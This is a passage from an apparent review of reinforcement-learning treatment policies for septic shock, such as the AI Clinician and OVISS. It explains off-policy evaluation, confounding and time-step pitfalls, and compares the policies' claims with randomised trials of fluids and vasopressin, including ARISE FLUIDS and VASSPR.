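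OVISS leaves fluid and the norepinephrine dose to clinicians only because its designers did not build it to recommend either. For vasopressin, it recommends starting or not starting at every hour of every stay, and does not defer to clinicians where the evidence is weak. Likewise, "no fluid and no vasopressor" is one of the 25 treatments the AI Clinician can recommend, not a way of deferring.

The AI Clinician excludes rare treatments in each state, then recommends the remaining treatment with the highest estimate, even if the runner-up is almost equal or both estimates come from a handful of patients. Excluding rare treatments therefore does not make the policy defer to usual care. To defer, it would need an interval for its gain over usual care in each state, and a rule to make no recommendation when that interval includes zero. The main results of both studies are averages over all patients,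 so they do not provide these intervals.

In OVISS, the association with survival disappeared among patients for whom the rule never recommended vasopressin, and among those whose clinicians had already started it within 12 hours. If the rule helps, the benefit is probably in patients for whom it recommends the drug and whose clinicians have not yet started it. But that group is very large, since the rule would give vasopressin to at least 5,698 more of the 10,217 patients than clinicians did. A cautious combined policy would begin with a few well-supported departures from practice.

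### Methods since 2025

Newer policies differ from earlier ones more in their algorithms than in the evidence behind them. In their review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) describe most of the data on AI for giving fluids as retrospective and hypothesis-generating. They add that reinforcement learning assumes there is no unmeasured confounding, which is rarely true, and see the lack of prospective randomised trials as a major barrier to adoption.

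Many researchers have also kept the AI Clinician's four-hour blocks. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 sepsis studies, including the AI Clinician, ten of which used only four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can fall and recover within four hours, and the block's average hides both the fall and the clinician's response.

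Sun and Tang trained policies with time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays. Steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. In hourly test data, for example, their two-hour policy had an estimated survival of 96.3%, against 94.1% for clinicians. However, that estimate effectively relied on about 47 stays, and the policies' treatment patterns differed substantially from the clinicians'.

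Much of the work on algorithms deals with treatments that are rare in the records, because their estimates are the most likely to be highest by chance. Sun and Tang used batch-constrained Q-learning, which rules out treatments that clinicians would have been unlikely to give to a patient in the same state. *medR*, a 2026 paper on designing better rewards, uses the same method. For sepsis, it trains on 7,501 patients and keeps the grid of 25 treatments.

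Pessimistic methods such as conservative Q-learning still allow treatments that seldom appear in the data, but lower their estimated value. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) use conservative Q-learning for daily decisions about steroids in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*. They developed their policy on MIMIC-IV and tested it on eICU. Testing on other hospitals' records can show whether a policy depends on one hospital's practices, but those records can be confounded in the same way.

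*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) measures how far each recorded decision is from its ten nearest neighbours, which are similar treatments given in similar states. The 30% of decisions with the closest neighbours keep their full reward, and the rest lose more of it the more isolated they are. This penalty raised the policy's agreement with clinicians' final decisions in a stay from 75.0% to 86.4%, but lowered agreement over the whole stay from 68.7% to 64.2%. Agreement is weak evidence of improvement, because a policy that copied clinicians perfectly would score 100% without changing treatment. Wanjari also reports that the policy's choices scored higher than the clinicians', but the scores came from the policy's own model.

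Other researchers build policies from language models. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SepsisAgent, in which a language model proposes several doses, tries each in a simulator and then chooses one. The simulator is a model fitted to 20,092 intensive-care stays, so any confounding in those records can distort its predictions. Access to the simulator did not reliably help general-purpose language models, and the estimated value of one, Gemini-3-Flash, fell by about half on one measure. The team therefore trained SepsisAgent to use the simulator, partly by reinforcement learning inside it.

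On 725 held-out stays, SepsisAgent had a higher estimated value than clinicians or the AI Clinician. It followed guideline rules in 97.95% of decisions, compared with 94.76% for clinicians and 87.24% for the AI Clinician. Extreme overdoses made up 0.14% of its decisions and 2.34% of the AI Clinician's. Wu and colleagues had penalised departures from guidelines during training, so the adherence figure partly reflects that training. They did not train on the overdose measure, so it is a fairer test. Both measures can help identify bad recommendations, but neither is evidence that patients would do better than under present care.

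In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) use a language model trained to imitate clinicians to propose eight treatments, some of which may be the same, and a second model trained on patient outcomes to pick one. On 500 held-out patients, the estimated gain over clinicians was 0.214 (interval 0.091 to 0.300), on a scale where death counts −1 and survival +1. Pei and colleagues warn against reading this as a change in mortality, which would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients in a group where 15 in 100 died. At a second hospital the gain was 0.058, and its interval included zero. The method still produced a gain when an ordinary numerical model replaced the language model, so the improvement seems to come from the selection step.

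That selection step includes a check that could have led to deferral. The outcome model makes two estimates for each proposed treatment, and a large gap between them is a rough sign that the data are thin. The policy drops treatments with a large gap if any others remain. If all eight have large gaps, it chooses the highest-scoring of them, so that clinicians always receive a recommendation.

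## Estimating an untried policy's value from past patients

Komorowski and colleagues had no patients treated by the AI Clinician, so they estimated its value, 84.5, from the records of patients whose clinicians chose the treatment. This is off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from data produced by another. Some methods reweight the patients whose treatment happened to match the policy, others predict outcomes with a model, and doubly robust methods do both.

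### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling uses the patients who happened to get the treatments that the policy would have given. They are rarer in the records than they would be if clinicians followed the policy, so the analyst gives them extra weight. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set out the weight w of one patient as a product with one factor for each decision in her stay:

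w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂)] × …

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives treatment a in state s, and b(a | s) is the probability that clinicians give it. If the policy recommends one treatment in each state, π is 1 when the patient got that treatment and 0 when she did not. A single mismatch during her stay therefore makes her weight zero.

With N patients and outcomes Y, the two common estimates of the policy's value are:

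Importance sampling: V = (sum of w × Y) / N

Weighted importance sampling: V = (sum of w × Y) / (sum of w)

In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, the best regime was to add vasopressin first and then give fluid if blood pressure stayed low. Clinicians started with vasopressin in 20% of patients and gave fluid to 20% of those whose pressure then stayed low.

| Patients who followed the regime | Number | Survived | Weight | Weight × survivors |
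|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressin, pressure restored | 100 | 90 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 450 |
| Vasopressin, then fluid | 20 | 14 | 1/(0.2 × 0.2) = 25 | 350 |

The other 880 patients have a weight of zero. The weights add up to 1,000, so both formulas give 800/1,000, or 80%, the same value as Q-learning.

The estimates agree here because the clinicians' probabilities came from the table. With real patient states, the analyst has to estimate those probabilities with a model. Suppose the model put the chance of fluid after vasopressin at 10% instead of 20%. The weight of each of those 20 patients would double to 50, and importance sampling would estimate survival at 115%. Weighted importance sampling would give 76.7%. Its estimate can't fall outside the range of the observed outcomes, but it is biased in small samples.

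Gottesman and colleagues tried these estimators on 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. The unweighted estimates fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude. They then relied on the weighted versions, but warned that such a large spread was a reason to be wary of those too.

### Predicting outcomes with a model

Fitted Q-evaluation needs no weights. It estimates Q(s, a), the average outcome if a patient in state s gets treatment a now and the policy's treatments from then on:

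Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))]

In this formula, r is any immediate reward, s′ is the patient's next state, π(s′) is the policy's treatment there and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The analyst starts with a guess for Q, fits a regression to the right-hand side, substitutes the fitted Q back into that side and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Q-learning works almost the same way but assumes the best available treatment at the next step instead of the policy's. In the invented hospital, the regime already gives the best available treatments, so both methods put its value at 80%.

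This method can use patients who followed the policy for only part of their stay, so its estimates vary less from sample to sample. But they depend on the regression, especially where the policy recommends something unusual. Gottesman and colleagues used a related model-based method and estimated the value of their learned policy at about 70. With their discounting, a value of 50 would mean that nobody died, and a value of 70 would also require the average stay to shrink from 13 four-hour blocks to fewer than six.

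Narrow intervals around such estimates can mislead. For one policy in Sun and Tang's time-step study, weighted importance sampling gave an interval almost four percentage points wide, while fitted Q-evaluation gave one 0.2 points wide. The narrower interval reflects variation from resampling patients but leaves out any error in the regression. For another policy, the fitted Q-evaluation estimate of 94.38 fell outside its own interval of 94.69 to 94.90.

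Doubly robust estimation starts with the model's prediction and uses weighted patients to correct it. The calculation runs backwards from the last decision:

Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × [rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions, and ρₜ is the ratio π/b for the decision at time t alone. The term in square brackets is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted.

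Suppose a model wrongly predicted 60% survival for patients who get fluid after vasopressin, but was right about everyone else. Its estimate of the regime's value would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%. Among the 20 patients who got this treatment, survival was ten points higher than predicted, and these patients carry half of the total weight (20 × 25 = 500 out of 1,000). So the correction adds five points, which brings the estimate back to 80%.

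In large samples, a doubly robust estimate is right if either the outcome model or the estimated probabilities of clinicians' treatment choices are right, but it may be wrong if both are wrong. Gottesman and colleagues found that a weighted doubly robust estimator gave their learned policy a higher value than the clinicians' policy. This advantage disappeared with weighted importance sampling, which uses no outcome model, and the highest-scoring policy was to treat no one.

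### How quickly the data run out

A few patients with large weights can dominate an estimate. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision:

Effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

In the invented hospital, 120 patients followed the regime, but the effective sample size is 1,000² / (100 × 5² + 20 × 25²), or about 67. A 95% interval for the regime's value would be roughly 70% to 90%. That includes the 74.8% survival under observed practice, so the 1,000 records aren't enough to establish that the regime is better.

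That regime has at most two decisions, whereas the AI Clinician's records covered up to 72 hours, or 18 four-hour steps. If clinicians match a fixed policy 90% of the time at each step, independently of earlier steps, they match it at all 18 steps for 0.9¹⁸ of patients, or about 1,500 out of 10,000. If they match it 70% of the time, the share is 0.7¹⁸, or about 16 out of 10,000.

Losses on this scale occur with real records. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, and on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. They also tried a policy that always chose the treatment clinicians most often gave in that state, which is as close to usual practice as a fixed policy can get. Only 167 patients matched it. Matching patients also tended to have shorter stays, which leave fewer chances for a mismatch. Those who matched the learned policy stayed an average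 of 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for all patients.

Analysts can avoid weights of zero by evaluating a less rigid policy. Sun and Tang assumed that their policies would follow the clinicians' pattern 10% of the time. The policies with estimated survival close to 100% still had small effective samples, and the estimates fell as the samples grew. One policy had an estimated survival of 96.9% from an effective sample of about two stays. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate would therefore tend to favor one with little evidence. Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size to prevent this, but they had no standard for choosing it and did so by hand.

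Deferral reduces the problem. As long as clinicians go on treating patients as before in the deferred states, π equals b there, so each deferred decision multiplies the patient's weight by 1. If clinicians agree with a policy 70% of the time and it makes a recommendation at only two of the 18 steps, about 49% of patients count towards the estimate, compared with 0.16% if it makes one at every step.

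### Unmeasured confounding and care at the end of life

More matching patients would not help if clinicians chose treatments for reasons missing from the data. In the invented hospital, 100 patients still had low blood pressure after vasopressin. Suppose 40 of them had fluid in their lungs, which nobody recorded, and clinicians gave all 40 norepinephrine. Of the other 60, 20 received intravenous fluid and 40 received norepinephrine. Survival was 30% for patients with fluid in their lungs and 70% for the rest, whichever treatment they received.

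These figures produce exactly the survival rates in the table, 70% after fluid and 50% after norepinephrine, so every method above would still estimate the regime's value at 80%. But if fluid makes no difference, 54% of these patients survive whichever treatment they get, and the true value is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 54% = 72%. Nothing in the records would show that the regime, which seemed 5.2 points better than observed practice, is 2.8 points worse.

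Analysts can calculate how much a hidden factor might lower a policy's estimated value. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that one estimate of a policy's value in a sepsis simulator fell from 0.55 to 0.38 as the analysis allowed for larger departures from the assumptions about the data.

Decisions to limit treatment in dying patients are an especially important hidden factor. When a patient or family chooses comfort care, clinicians may reduce a vasopressor even though the patient is getting worse. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) cites a review in which 0% to 84% of deaths in intensive care followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. The paper's data had no labels for goals of care, so a dose reduced because the patient had recovered could look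 the same as one reduced because the patient was dying.

Ren and Liao trained two models on MIMIC-III. The first imitated clinicians and used both the patient's measurements and earlier treatments as inputs. The second did not use earlier treatments and was trained partly on outcomes. The imitating model had a slightly higher estimated value under fitted Q-evaluation, 65.3 against 63.4. They then changed each patient's lactate in the data, and nothing else, and compared the models' recommendations. As lactate rose to moderately high levels, the overall intensity of treatment recommended by the imitating model fell by about 15%. The intensity recommended by the other model rose by about 10%, in line with guidelines that call for more support.

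The model with the more worrying response therefore got the better score. Ren and Liao inferred that comfort care explains that response, but this is less certain because they had no labels to check it. The lactate result also comes from a single training run of each model, and the measure of intensity combines fluid with vasopressor. Raising lactate alone creates some combinations of measurements that real patients seldom have.

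Comfort care can cause a different error in estimates of value. Death usually follows withdrawal of treatment, so low doses look more dangerous in the records than they are, and a policy that keeps treating may look better than it is. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients from whom clinicians had withdrawn treatment, which should reduce this bias. This exclusion would not remove patients whose clinicians had quietly agreed not to increase treatment.

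Limiting the treatments a policy can choose from can also distort it. When ventilation was the only treatment Gottesman and colleagues let a model choose, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians used it. The excess disappeared once the model could also choose fluid and vasopressors. Without those options, the model had used ventilation as a stand-in for more care in general. OVISS can also recommend only one treatment, vasopressin, which might partly explain why it would give the drug to 87% of patients.

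### Coarse states and time steps

Even if the records contain every important factor, the analyst can lose some of them when summarising the patient. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups, or states, and learned a policy from them. They then repeated this four times with the same data but a different random start for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. Some disagreement between near-equal options is unsurprising when there are 25 treatments to choose from, but most of a patient's recommendations depended on the arbitrary random start. This is a particular problem for certifying a policy state by state, because another run would produce different states.

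Averaging measurements within each time step also loses information. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 for one hour, a clinician starts a vasopressor, and the pressure is 75 for the next three hours. The four-hour average is about 69, above the usual target of 65. The record then shows a patient with adequate pressure who got a vasopressor, and a policy could learn to give the drug to such patients.

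The error arises partly because the analyst treats the pressure in a block as the reason for giving the drug, when that pressure already includes the drug's effect. Sun and Tang avoid this by pairing the measurements in each block with the treatment in the next one. Their state contains nothing that happened after the decision, but it can miss a sudden fall in pressure that the clinician was responding to. Shorter blocks make this less likely but add decisions, so fewer patients are treated as the policy recommends at every decision.

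The following results from their study are for policies trained on two-hour steps. Sun and Tang chose a policy separately for each length of test block, so the rows can refer to different policies. Patient survival under the clinicians' care was 94.1%.

| Length of test blocks | Estimated survival under the policy | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96.3% | 94.1% to 98.0% | 47 |
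| 2 hours | 95.2% | 92.6% to 97.1% | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9% | 92.7% to 96.8% | 163 |
| 8 hours | 94.1% | 92.5% to 96.0% | 327 |

The apparent gain over clinicians falls from 2.2 points to almost nothing as the blocks get longer. The intervals around these estimates overlap heavily, so chance could explain much of the change. But a data-processing choice can evidently move the estimate by as much as the benefit a researcher hopes to find.

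Evaluating a policy on data resampled into the same regular time blocks as its training data may miss problems caused by the resampling. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tests this with a navigation task and a simulator of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, where researchers can try a policy and observe the results. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a related simulated trial, concludes that policies trained on regular blocks adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular times. Standard retrospective evaluation could not detect this weakness when the test data had been processed the same way.

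### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Several of these problems came up in a public argument soon after the AI Clinician appeared. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, began with the original paper's result that, in most of its 500 models, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors had a higher estimated value than clinicians' practice.

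Jeter and colleagues blamed the estimator. Only patients who got neither treatment matched the zero-drug policy, and they were healthier to begin with. Almost two-thirds of the patients in the study never received a vasopressor. The critics argued that the AI Clinician could benefit similarly. If it disagreed with clinicians about a very sick patient who then died, the death would count against the clinicians but carry almost no weight in its own score.

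They also tried to reproduce the work using one-hour steps and 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluid and vasopressors. In this sicker group, where 40% died, their best policy had an estimated value equivalent to about 30% mortality. Yet the policy recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure was below target for much of a 15-hour period.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, replied the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that weighted importance sampling had evaluated the zero-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, so its score was not comparable with the others. They argued that the AI Clinician did not have the same advantage, because it recommended vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them, and a bias towards untreated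 patients would have led it to recommend no treatment.

This is a good answer to the charge that the AI Clinician had learned to withhold treatment. But it doesn't make the comparison with clinicians reliable, because the patients who match a policy can be unrepresentative in other ways, such as having short stays. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who helped create the AI Clinician, also co-wrote the 2018 paper that reported this problem.

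As evidence of overlap, the reply also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians in the training data had given the recommended treatment at least 5% of the time, so the policy mostly chose treatments that some clinicians used. But 5% is a low threshold for evaluating a whole stay, because each decision at that level multiplies a patient's weight by 20, and two in a row multiply it by 400. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, clinicians had given the recommended treatment less than 5% of the time.

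To show that their model fitted the data, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records, and the average length of stay was also very close. This comparison tests the model where data are most plentiful, so it provides little evidence about the outcomes of treatments that clinicians seldom chose.

Komorowski and colleagues were more convincing about the attempted reproduction. Jeter and colleagues had used different patients and a different model, so their results could not show that the original ones were irreproducible. The example patient was also unusual, because her clinicians had tolerated a mean pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, probably for some reason outside the data. Komorowski and colleagues also defended using 90-day survival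 as the only reward, since trials had found that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output can make long-term survival worse. They accepted that four-hour steps were coarse and said that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same difficulty with untreated patients, and its researchers chose not to use off-policy evaluation.

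Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, called for a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for dynamic treatment regimes. They compared ten policies on MIMIC-III sepsis data in 17,550 evaluations, using nine evaluation measures and three reward definitions. The algorithms' performance varied significantly with these choices, and policies that picked treatments at random sometimes outscored the learned ones. Luo and colleagues recommend including random, zero-drug and maximum-drug policies in every study. If one of these appears to beat clinicians, the evaluation is probably flawed.

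### Why patients treated as the policy advised die less often

Many studies, including the AI Clinician study, plot mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses and find that mortality is lowest where the two doses agree. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar pattern.

A bad policy can produce the same pattern. Suppose a hospital gives no vasopressor to 800 patients, of whom 10% die, and gives it to 200 sicker patients, of whom 40% die. A policy of never using vasopressors would match the clinicians' decisions only in the first group. Patients treated as the policy advised would have a quarter of the mortality of the others, even if the drug had saved many lives.

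Gottesman and colleagues drew these plots for their learned policy, for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. All three plots showed the lowest mortality where the recommended and actual doses were close, and for vasopressors the plots were indistinguishable. Most doses in the data were small, so a large gap between the two doses usually meant that the patient had received a very high dose, and those patients were the sickest. The plots mainly showed that sicker patients get more treatment and die more often.

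Adjusting for recorded severity, as Kalimouttou and colleagues did for OVISS, makes the comparison fairer but does not account for any unrecorded differences between patients. To conclude that following the policy saves lives, a researcher needs groups of patients who would have had the same prospects if treated the same way. Grouping patients by whether their clinicians' treatment matched the policy does not ensure this.

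### Rejecting policies and choosing candidates for trials

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) suggested that readers of such studies ask whether the algorithm had all the variables that influenced clinicians' decisions, how many patients the evaluation effectively used, and whether the policy would behave as intended with new patients. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal were again among the co-authors of the guidelines, which appeared a month before the critique by Jeter and colleagues. The guidelines remain useful for ruling out policies.

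An analyst can reject a policy that recommends treatments clinicians almost never gave to similar patients, because any estimate of its value would be unreliable. An analyst can also reject a policy if its advantage disappears under another reasonable estimator or if it does no better than random doses. Ren and Liao changed one measurement at a time, which can reveal responses that no clinician would accept. They describe their tests as a safety screen that a policy must pass before a trial in patients, because a policy can respond sensibly to lactate without improving survival.

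Confounding can also make a good policy look bad, so some rejections will be mistaken. These mistakes delay useful treatments, but mistakenly approving a policy based on records alone would expose patients to harmful treatment.

Records can help researchers decide which of the remaining policies to test. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) recommend staying close to what physicians already do, and consider small changes to existing policies a suitable goal. The best candidates are changes that some clinicians already make often for patients like those who would be affected. Starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose is one example.

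## What randomised trials found about fluids and vasopressin

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. OVISS would have started vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses and in many more patients. Researchers have since run randomised trials of both kinds of change, though none of the trials used a learned policy.

### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

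Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) ran the ARISE FLUIDS trial at 51 sites in three countries. They enrolled adults who came to an emergency department with septic shock and still had low blood pressure after at least a litre of fluid. According to Critical Care Reviews, the trial addresses the decision clinicians face after the first litre, whether to give more fluid or start a vasopressor sooner.

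In the vasopressor group, clinicians stopped the fluid and started a vasopressor at once, though they could still give 250 millilitres of fluid at a time if the patient's circulation stayed poor. In the fluids group, they gave as much as another litre in the first hour, then 500 millilitres at a time, and turned to vasopressors once they judged that the patient had had enough fluid. Clinicians followed the assigned strategy for six to 24 hours. The researchers randomised 1,000 patients and analysed the 963 for whom they had consent.

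| | Earlier vasopressors | More fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 481 | 482 |
| Median fluid in the next 24 hours | 1,140 ml | 2,248 ml |
| Received a vasopressor in that time | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median days alive and out of hospital by day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Died by day 90 | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 76.5% | 67.8% |

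The 95% interval for the difference in days alive and out of hospital runs from 2.7 fewer to 2.7 more. Peake and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of seven days, which this interval excludes. The effect on deaths is less certain, because the relative risk of dying by day 90 was 1.14 with earlier vasopressors and its interval (0.85 to 1.54) runs from 15% fewer deaths to 54% more. Pulmonary oedema was much rarer with earlier vasopressors, but clinicians knew which treatment each patient was getting, and Peake and colleagues think this may have affected reporting.

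Two earlier trials, CLASSIC (2022) and CLOVERS (2023), also found no survival benefit from restricting fluid. Morgenstern (2026), in *ARISE FLUIDS*, notes that patients in those trials had already received more fluid when they enrolled, so ARISE FLUIDS is the better test of early treatment. Observational studies, the kind of evidence learned policies draw on, had suggested that less fluid would be better, but three trials have now failed to confirm this.

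These results don't show that the AI Clinician is wrong, because it would have left most decisions without a vasopressor and could recommend more fluid for one patient and less for another. But its estimated value implied that deaths would fall by at least half. In ARISE FLUIDS, a general move towards less fluid and earlier vasopressors did not achieve this, and even the favourable end of the interval is only a 15% reduction. Nearly all of the claimed gain would therefore have to come from choosing the right dose for each patient rather than from the overall shift in treatment.

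ARISE FLUIDS also provides little evidence about patients whose treatment seemed obvious. Clinicians and researchers left out more than half of the 2,080 eligible patients. Morgenstern points out that the most common reasons were that a patient clearly needed fluid or had an illness, such as heart failure, that made fluid risky. The trial's result applies to the patients about whom clinicians were unsure. A learned policy might be especially useful for these patients, but the choice of treatment may also matter least for them.

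The trial offers only weak hints about which patients might benefit. Among patients with lower severity-of-illness scores, the vasopressor group had 2.6 more days alive and out of hospital (interval −1.0 to 6.3). Among sicker patients, the vasopressor group had 1.1 fewer (−5.1 to 1.9). The difference between these two estimates has an interval of roughly −1.4 to 8.7 days, so chance could easily explain it.

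### Trials of vasopressin before 2026

ARISE FLUIDS did not specifically test vasopressin. Among patients on any vasopressor, about 17% in each group received it. The main early evidence on vasopressin comes from VASST, a double-blind trial published in 2008 and summarised by Critical Care Reviews. At 27 centres, patients already on a vasopressor received either low-dose vasopressin or more norepinephrine.

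Overall, the 778 patients did no better on vasopressin. The exception was patients with less severe shock, who needed less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, a review of these drugs, reports that 26.5% of this group had died at 28 days with vasopressin, compared with 35.7% with norepinephrine. At 90 days, the rates were 35.8% and 46.1%. For a 70-kilogram patient, that threshold is about 0.21 micrograms per kilogram per minute, almost the same as the median norepinephrine dose at which OVISS would start vasopressin.

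To show that vasopressin works differently in less severe shock, an analyst has to test whether its effect there differs from its effect in more severe shock. This is called an interaction test, and a benefit in one group is not a substitute for it. Omnicuris, a medical education service, notes that the test was inconclusive in VASST. The result was a reason to run another trial, but it did not justify treating patients with less severe shock differently.

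VASST did not test early treatment either, because patients in the vasopressin group waited an average of 11.9 hours between meeting the entry criteria and getting the study drug, according to NEJM Clinician. The VANISH researchers started sooner, randomising 409 patients within six hours of the onset of shock to receive vasopressin or norepinephrine as the first vasopressor. NEJM Clinician reports no difference in days free of kidney failure, but the researchers cautioned that their confidence interval for the kidney outcome still included a clinically important benefit (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2016). Mortality did not differ significantly either. VANISH also replaced norepinephrine with vasopressin, whereas OVISS adds vasopressin to norepinephrine.

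Hospital records seemed to favour starting vasopressin early. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* describes an analysis in which patients who started vasopressin when their norepinephrine dose was 28 micrograms per minute had nearly twice the odds of death of those who started at 9. But a high norepinephrine dose at that point can mean that clinicians waited too long or that the patient was very ill. After adjustment for severity, the time from the onset of shock to the first dose of vasopressin was not clearly linked to death. Separating these explanations requires a trial that assigns the norepinephrine dose at which vasopressin starts.

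### VASSPR

That trial was VASSPR, in which Peltan and colleagues hypothesised that starting vasopressin earlier would reduce mortality. They cited the VASST subgroup in their rationale. Every month, 13 hospitals switched between starting vasopressin when a patient's total dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and starting it when the dose reached 0.4. The total is expressed as the equivalent amount of norepinephrine.

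The hospitals built the strategy into their electronic orders. When a clinician ordered norepinephrine for septic shock, the standard order set also offered vasopressin with that month's threshold, and nurses started vasopressin once the patient's norepinephrine dose reached it. Clinicians could choose another threshold or not use vasopressin. The trial had no exclusion criteria, so it included patients whose norepinephrine dose never reached 0.1 and whose treatment would have been the same under either strategy.

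The results appeared in October 2026. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports that the trial included 3,959 adults. It also reports that survival, time out of hospital and other measures of recovery were similar in the two groups over 28 days. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was slightly more common with the early start. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports that neither mortality nor any other outcome improved.

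VASSPR's two thresholds lie on either side of the median doses in the OVISS study, which were 0.20 under the rule and 0.37 among clinicians. The proportions of patients treated are also comparable. Peltan and colleagues expected about 70% of patients to reach a dose of 0.1, so about that many would receive vasopressin under the early strategy if clinicians followed it. The OVISS rule would give it to 87%.

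The trial was large enough to detect a substantial benefit. Its planners expected to enrol 2,050 patients, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%, but they enrolled almost twice as many. If about a third of patients died, as the planners assumed, the 95% interval for the difference in mortality would extend about three percentage points on either side of the estimate.

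VASSPR could still have missed a smaller benefit. Suppose early vasopressin lowers the odds of death by 19%, as the main OVISS result would suggest if it were causal, but only in the 70% of patients whose dose reaches 0.1. Their mortality would fall from the 40% that the planners assumed to about 35%. Mortality across the whole trial would fall by about 3.5 percentage points, and VASSPR would have had roughly a 65% chance of detecting that. Some clinicians will also have departed from the assigned threshold, which makes the two groups more alike and lowers that chance further.

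Peltan told Europa Press that it is safe to wait to see whether a patient gets worse before starting an expensive infusion that may prove unnecessary. That is a reasonable reading for most clinicians, but an interval this wide would not rule out one or two extra deaths per 100 patients from waiting.

### What an average result implies for OVISS

Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician, thinks OVISS showed that patients do better when vasopressin starts earlier and at much lower norepinephrine doses. She does not think it showed that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. Hers is the simplest interpretation of OVISS, but VASSPR directly tested starting vasopressin earlier and did not find the benefit.

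Earlier trials already gave reason to doubt a large effect. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians interpreting such studies, compares OVISS with earlier trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. The pooled relative risk of death in those trials was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04), so the benefit in OVISS was larger than they suggested it would be. According to the guide, the VASST subgroups and several observational studies also made it plausible that timing and the choice of patients matter. VASSPR has since weakened the case for starting vasopressin earlier in general.

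But a rule that adapts to each patient could still work if a fixed threshold does not. In this invented example, half of the patients do better with an early start and half with a late one:

| Patients | Mortality, early start | Mortality, late start |
|---|---|---|
| Half who benefit from an early start | 28% | 34% |
| Half who benefit from a late start | 38% | 32% |
| All | 33% | 33% |

A trial that compared an early start for everyone with a late start for everyone would find no difference. Choosing the time by tossing a coin would leave mortality at 33%. A rule that picked the better time for 70% of patients would reduce mortality to 31.8%, and a rule that always picked it would reduce mortality to 30%.

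OVISS can gain little by choosing whom to treat, because it would treat almost everyone. Suppose that giving vasopressin early to all patients leads to the same mortality as usual care. OVISS differs from this by leaving out 13 patients in every 100. That choice alone could save four lives per 100 only if vasopressin raised mortality among those 13 by about 31 percentage points. Vasopressin's pooled relative risk is close to 1, and researchers would probably have noticed if it did that much harm to about one patient in eight.

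The best defence of OVISS is therefore that it may time vasopressin better than a fixed threshold does. The rule doesn't depend on the norepinephrine dose alone, so it can start vasopressin at 0.1 in one patient and at 0.3 in another. VASSPR's early threshold was also half the median norepinephrine dose at which OVISS would start vasopressin. If vasopressin helps only within a short period, a threshold of 0.1 could be too early for many patients and 0.4 too late, and both groups in VASSPR would have missed the benefit. The OVISS study provides some evidence for this. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that outcomes were worse when clinicians started vasopressin even earlier than the rule advised.

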